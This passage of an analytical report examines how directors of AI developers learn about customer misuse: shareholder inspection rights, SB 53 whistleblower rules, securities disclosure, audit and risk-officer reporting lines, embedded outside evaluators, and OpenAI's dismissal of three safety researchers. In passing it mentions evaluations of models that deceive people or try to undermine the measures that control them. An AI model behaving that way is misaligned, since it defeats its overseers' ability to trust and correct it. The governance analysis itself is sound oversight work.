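Much of this evidence comes from Section 220, a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose. The Boeing shareholders used it to obtain more than 630,000 pages. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to a list of formal records, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received. Shareholders can now get emails and other internal records only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has no minutes or the shareholder can show a compelling need.

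A shareholder with a proper purpose could still find out whether a board paper mentioned misuse, since board papers are formal records. It would be harder to prove what management knew at the time, because the threat intelligence team's case files aren't on the list. Developers' public reports can supply some of that evidence. For example, Anthropic has published the month it detected GTG-1002, so a shareholder could compare that date with the board's minutes for autumn 2025. A shareholder couldn't make this comparison for a case the company never published.

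SpaceX's shareholders may find it even harder to sue on the company's behalf. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to bar such suits by shareholders who hold less than a minimum stake. That minimum can be as high as 3 per cent, which few investors could afford in SpaceX's case.

### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against wider interests. Delaware law presumes that they have done so if their decision was informed and disinterested, and a sensible person could approve it.

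The requirement to be informed gives directors a legal reason to ask for misuse findings. They can hardly weigh the interests of fraud victims against the cost of a better classifier without knowing about the fraud. But a director could probably meet the requirement by getting a general briefing before a decision, and the law doesn't specify what the briefing must contain.

Only shareholders, not the victims, can enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Once Anthropic is listed, many investors would qualify. But by default, failing to balance these interests doesn't count as bad faith, so shareholders would more likely win an order to change a decision than damages from the directors.

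Public benefit corporations must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have served their mission and the people they affect. A developer could use the report to explain how it handles misuse, but it can largely choose what to cover.

OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety than Anthropic's, because the attorneys general's conditions bar them from considering shareholders' profits in safety decisions, while Anthropic's directors still weigh profit. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be one way to do this, but its trustees aren't directors, and the *Caremark* duty doesn't apply to them as trustees. Their duties depend on the trust agreement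 and the law of trusts.

### SB 53's quarterly reports to directors

SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, also has a rule about what directors must receive. It requires large frontier developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of the most serious safety incidents can report a breach of the law or activities that pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

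The developer must investigate and give the employee monthly updates. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the developer must also share "the disclosures and responses" of this process with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share them with that person.

The statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, although the National Law Review describes the duty as sharing "summaries" of them. Directors given a summary might read only that an employee "raised concerns about classifier coverage", when she had reported that the classifier had missed dozens of requests about a pathogen and that her manager had told her to stop looking. Directors have good reason to ask for the original, with anything that could identify the employee removed.

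Anthropic already promises its board quarterly updates on possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires a similar practice and extends it to dangers that don't involve a breach of any rule. An investigator who believes a working safeguard is far too weak could therefore report a catastrophic danger through this channel, even if her managers have followed company policy.

But the channel depends on an employee being worried enough to write. If the threat intelligence team found a serious case and everyone agreed on how to handle it, nobody would have reason to file a disclosure. Most fraud, propaganda and hacking would also fall below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, as would most disputes about users who might be planning violence. SB 53 requires developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use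 internally, but it doesn't require them to give directors copies.

It isn't entirely clear which companies must share disclosures with directors. The rule applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer. That count relied on public information, so it doesn't show that Anthropic or Google was exempt. xAI's status may also have changed when SpaceX acquired it in February, because the law counts the revenue of companies under common control.

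### The EU code and the White House accord

Unlike SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers how the board organises its oversight. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, meaning severe risks that could spread widely through society. The code gives this role to either "the management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company usually means the board, or another suitable independent body. A developer can meet the requirement by assigning the role to a board committee, such as one for risk or audit.

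The people responsible must have the resources they need, including "access to information and knowledge". The company must also arrange for someone to assure the supervisory body that its risk management is adequate. A committee could use these provisions to ask how management knows that its safeguards against hackers work. The code also covers more kinds of misuse than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since the code's systemic risks include help with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as well as chemical and biological weapons.

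None of this guarantees that directors will see a particular finding. Management could assure them that the process was sound without mentioning the group that got past it. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but it can try to show compliance in other ways.

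The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it wouldn't by itself be the kind of legal violation that usually supports an oversight claim. The auditor could help directors check management's account of misuse if the audit covered how the company detects and reports it. The committee might also help them do this, but it could protect them in court even if it hears very little about misuse. After SolarWinds, directors can answer many oversight claims by pointing to a committee that meets and occasionally hears about the risk.

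### What listed companies must disclose

US securities rules mainly require companies to describe their oversight to investors. In its annual proxy statement, a listed company must disclose "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight" of the company. These disclosures are one reason outsiders know which committees oversee AI at Alphabet and Meta. A company can comply by naming a committee and describing its role in general terms, without saying how many cases of misuse the committee saw.

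The rules on cybersecurity are more specific. Since 2023, listed companies have had to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity threats. If a committee is responsible, they must name it and explain "the processes by which the board or such committee is informed about such risks". If AI developers made a similar disclosure about misuse, outsiders would learn much of what they want to know about those developers' boards.

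But these rules are about threats to the company's own systems and data. They would apply if hackers stole Anthropic's customer records, but probably not if hackers used Claude to steal another company's records, because Anthropic's own systems might be unharmed. A listed developer must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but this requirement too is limited to incidents involving the developer's own systems and data. A misuse scandal that threatened the company's business might still need disclosure under other rules.

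Warnings to investors can create another reason to tell directors about misuse. Facebook had warned investors that someone might improperly obtain or use its users' data. Investors sued, alleging that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let part of the case proceed, and the Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the issue. An AI developer that warns investors that criminals "may" defeat its safeguards therefore needs to check whether criminals have already defeated them.

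Directors have a strong personal reason to check a share prospectus. Investors can sue them over a material misstatement or omission, and don't have to prove bad faith as they would in a *Caremark* case. Directors, unlike the company itself, can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation and had good reason to believe the prospectus was accurate. Before signing, a developer's director would be wise to ask the head of threat intelligence whether any finding contradicts the prospectus's statements about safeguards. She would have less legal reason to ask again the following year, unless the company was selling more shares.

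## Reporting lines that bypass management

Delaware law allows directors to have only a limited reporting system if they set it up in good faith. A board that wants to know more about misuse can create a direct reporting line, which lets staff, auditors or outside evaluators report to directors without management's approval. The line's independence depends largely on what management is allowed to change in the report and who can dismiss the person making it.

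### Auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best-established reporting line that bypasses management runs from a company's outside auditor to its board. Before 2002, executives at many US companies in practice chose the auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who questioned the accounts risked losing a client. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the Act, a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, who reports directly to the committee.

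If the auditor and management have discussed different ways of presenting a figure, the auditor must tell the committee what those alternatives were and which one the auditor preferred. Management still prepares the accounts and can argue for its own choice, but it can't keep the alternatives from the directors.

The law hasn't ended management's influence. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*. The auditors described audit committees as much more active than before, but some said management still had a great deal of say over which auditor was hired.

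Auditors can also check a company's figures against detailed accounting standards. No such standards exist for deciding which misuse findings are serious, so an AI developer's board would have to write its own before anyone could tell whether management had followed them.

### A chief risk officer

A chief risk officer assesses the dangers a company faces but doesn't run the business that creates them. At an AI developer, the threat intelligence team could send its findings to both this officer and the executive in charge of safety. The officer would write a separate assessment and send it to a board committee. In it, the officer might conclude that thirty small frauds had exposed the same weak safeguard. The chief executive could attach a reply but not edit the assessment.

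A direct reporting line to the board would achieve little if the chief executive could dismiss the officer who uses it or set her bonus. Federal Reserve rules address part of the problem at large US banks by requiring the chief risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An AI developer could also require a board committee's consent before anyone dismissed the officer or cut her pay.

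Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer couldn't fill this role, because the officer helps make the decisions that the directors would want someone independent to assess.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's procedures work, including those of its risk officer. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argued that AI developers should have internal auditors who give the board assurance about how management handles risk. Schuett pointed out that dangerous capabilities can emerge unnoticed, that it is hard to prevent a released model from causing harm, and that developers didn't seem to be following best practices in managing such risks.

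To audit misuse reporting, the head of internal audit would get the committee to approve a plan. Her staff might then draw 50 closed cases at random and follow each one from the first flag to the last person who heard about it. They would check whether analysts had applied the company's rules and whether the serious cases had reached the board paper. Management could correct factual errors in the draft and add a response, but the auditors' conclusions would go to the committee unchanged. Under the profession's standards, the board should decide whether to appoint or remove the head of internal audit, even if she deals with the chief executive on everyday matters.

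Schuett accepts that audits create friction and that senior management can capture the auditors, which could happen if executives controlled their promotions. The auditors must also be able to recognise a bad practice. A former accountant might confirm that an analyst had signed every form but not notice that the classifier missed most requests in Vietnamese.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers who should do this work and how often. An outside firm would be more independent than the developer's own staff but would need access to sensitive information. Frequent audits would keep up with changing safeguards but take more staff time. For misuse, a sensible compromise might be for a small internal team to check a few cases every quarter and an outside firm to check the team once a year.

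### Private meetings with the head of threat intelligence

A safety committee could also meet separately with the head of the threat intelligence team, the person who knows most about misuse. The New York Stock Exchange already requires audit committees to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor.

The committee's chair would schedule the meeting for every quarter, so that asking for one wouldn't look like an accusation. Executives would leave the room, and the head of the team would describe the worst cases in her own words, along with any recommendation management had rejected and any finding she thought should have been in the board paper. Management could give its view at another session but wouldn't approve her notes beforehand. Boeing's directors allegedly accepted management's assurances after the first 737 MAX crash, and a private session with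 safety engineers might have given them reasons to doubt those assurances.

Her boss would normally still decide her pay and whether she kept her job. The committee could require management to tell the chair before dismissing or demoting her, and the chair could interview her if she left. These measures would give her less protection than an outside auditor has, but they would cost little and a board could introduce them at its next meeting.

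### Confidential channels for staff

An analyst may know about a case that her manager has suppressed, and a private meeting with that manager won't help. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

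Under such a system, the analyst might write to an outside firm, which would remove identifying details and send her complaint to a designated director. The director could ask her questions through the firm without learning her name. Management would investigate, but it couldn't rewrite the complaint or withhold it from the director.

Anonymity is hard to protect in a small team. If only four people worked on a case, an executive might be able to work out from the details alone which of them wrote to the board. The company would also need to protect staff from dismissal once someone had guessed who they were.

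Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its own policy does not cover most misuse, and neither does the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it does not describe either as anonymous, so an analyst worried about a serious fraud might have to give her name to report it.

In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Schatz asked the company to describe its whistleblower channels and "to whom those channels report". Five people familiar with the matter say that staff concerns about weak internal security were passed to OpenAI's executives and its board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), a Romanian account of a Reuters story. The company replies that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.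 The sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear whether the warnings reached directors directly or through management.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

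Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, one of the groups that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story on NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted text.

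UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which has its inspectors chosen by regulators, Anthropic chose METR itself.

Anthropic's directors and trustees can read whatever METR publishes. It isn't established whether METR can also go to them privately, for example to show them a passage that Anthropic has redacted. METR's access is of limited use for assessing misuse because it excludes customer data, and threat intelligence files consist largely of what customers typed.

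SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report on a subject closer to misuse, chemical and biological weapons. But it has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

At OpenAI, at least one evaluator can report to directors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can request redactions in the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the complete findings. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to executives and the SSC, and if that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This is probably the clearest published example of reporting to an AI developer's directors that management can't edit.

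Management still influences what Transluce will find. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what OpenAI refused. The pilot lasts only six weeks, starting in early December 2026.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as three other assessors. OpenAI's protocols for assessors cover oversight and dispute resolution, so Transluce may not be the only assessor with a route to the SSC.

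However, the projects OpenAI has announced don't focus on misuse by customers. Transluce is checking OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine the measures that control them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look for bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' inner workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The SSC could therefore get frank outside reports about models that deceive people, but still depend on management to learn about criminals who use them.

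Employees can't freely use the evaluators as a confidential channel either. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An analyst whose manager had buried a finding would be unlikely to want OpenAI involved. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but concluded that they fall well short of what Altman had promised.

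The table compares the designs. The rows for staff show how a board could set up those designs, and the first and last rows describe existing arrangements.

| Who reports | To whom | What management may change | Who can dismiss the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Audit committee | Nothing in the auditor's report | The audit committee |
| Chief risk officer | Board committee and chief executive | May add a reply | The chief executive, with the committee's consent |
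| Head of internal audit | Board committee | May correct facts and add a response | The board |
| Head of threat intelligence | Board committee, in private | Nothing | Management, after telling the chair |
| Employee with a concern | A named director, through an outside firm | Nothing | Management, within the limits of rules against retaliation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The SSC and the public | May seek redactions in the public version only | Not established; OpenAI approves the staff beforehand |

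### Evidence from banks

The closest statistical evidence on direct reporting lines comes from the financial crisis. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) measured the performance of a sample of 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive had significantly better share returns and return on equity. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

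Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at 72 large US bank holding companies. The index included measures such as the chief risk officer's seniority, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and the experience of the board's risk committee. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

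Neither study proves that the reporting line protected the banks. A cautious chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. The bank would then have done well even if the officer had reported to the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli's index also combines several features, so it can't isolate the effect of access to directors.

The results don't transfer directly to AI developers either. A bank's risk officer can draw on decades of data about defaults, and the bank loses money if she is wrong. An AI developer can't count the misuse it fails to detect, and most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Its directors might therefore have less reason than a bank's to act on an equally clear warning. The bank studies suggest that direct reporting lines are worth trying, but don't show how much difference to expect.

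### How much a second route adds

In the earlier calculation, four people in management's chain each passed on 90 per cent of important findings, and the board heard of 66 per cent. If the board added a second route that brought it half of all important findings, independently of the first, it would also hear of half of the 34 per cent that management's chain lost, for a total of 83 per cent. If each person in the chain passed on only 80 per cent, the second route would raise the total from 41 to 70 per cent.

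These gains depend on the two routes failing for unrelated reasons. If both start with the same threat intelligence team, neither can deliver a case the team missed. Similarly, an embedded evaluator who reads only the files that management selects can't report a case that those files omit.

Fear of reprisal can also make the routes fail on the same findings. Suppose a company makes twenty important findings in a year, and five of them would embarrass an executive. Managers pass on few of those five, and staff are afraid to report them directly to the board.

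| Kind of finding | Number | Reported by management | Reported directly | Reported by either route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| Embarrassing to an executive | 5 | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| All | 20 | 66% | 50% | 79% |

Management still passes on 66 per cent of findings overall and the direct route still catches half, but together they deliver 79 per cent rather than 83. Although the total falls only slightly, directors hear of nearly all the ordinary findings but only about two of the five embarrassing ones, which are the main reason for having a direct line. The figures are invented, like those in the earlier calculation, but they show why a board should care more about what a second route adds to what management passes on than about how many reports it produces.

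### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. This work was not about misuse by customers, but anyone at OpenAI thinking of taking a misuse finding to an outsider or a director would probably have followed the case closely.

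The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help with its review. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

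Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that "nothing was put in writing" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

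OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the use of Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

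OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled, so outsiders can't check either account. A company may have good reasons to withhold such details, including protecting employees' privacy and the secrets themselves. It's also unclear how firm the rules were. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

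They addressed the letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. OpenAI's research leaders, who are part of management, answered publicly, but the SSC doesn't appear to have done so. It isn't known whether the committee heard about the investigation before the dismissals or examined the dismissals afterwards. Its role in the Transluce pilot, announced in November, doesn't settle either question.

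In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the summer's breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. A full answer would show how much the committee could do for an employee who turned to it.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it.

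The SSC could address this by reviewing the evidence in the dispute confidentially and telling staff whether it agreed with the decision. In future cases, it could require management to consult its chair before dismissing anyone who had recently reported to the committee or worked with an outside reviewer. These employees would still have to follow confidentiality rules, but someone other than their accuser would check whether they had broken those rules.

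### Objections to direct lines

One practical objection is that directors could receive too many reports, particularly if staff used the channel to reopen arguments they had lost. A board can limit this by meeting regularly with only a few people and having the chair or an analyst sort the other reports. If the analyst works for the committee, management won't regain control over which reports directors see.

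A more serious worry is that executives will feel less responsible. If the head of threat intelligence reports a weak safeguard straight to directors, the executive who runs it may wait for instructions, and directors may start making decisions they don't understand well enough. The usual answer is to let information bypass management while directors' orders still go through it. Directors would hear about the safeguard and then ask the executive for a plan. The executive should normally get a copy of the report when directors do, unless it contains an accusation against them.

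Direct lines also increase the risk of leaks. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room for the company's leaders, according to Mediafax. Developers also worry that outside evaluators could leak details of a model's design, which are valuable to competitors. But directors and auditors routinely handle secrets, and a misuse report seldom needs to explain how a model works. The committee could read the most sensitive cases on the developer's premises without taking copies.

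Users' privacy is harder to protect because the evidence of misuse often consists of private conversations. Directors can usually judge a case from a description without names, such as "a user posed as a bank trainer and got 40 scam messages". An auditor checking whether that description is fair may need to read the original conversation, so the company should limit how many people can read the originals and record each time someone does. Such reading still intrudes on users' privacy, including that of innocent users whose conversations the classifier flagged by mistake.

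Lawyers may object that a direct line puts directors at legal risk. SolarWinds' directors couldn't have acted in bad faith by ignoring the warning about the company's password, because nobody had told them about it. A director who hears from the head of threat intelligence that a safeguard is failing loses that defence, and her notes may later become evidence. The risk is greatest if she does nothing. She can protect herself by asking management for a plan, checking that managers carry it out and recording both.
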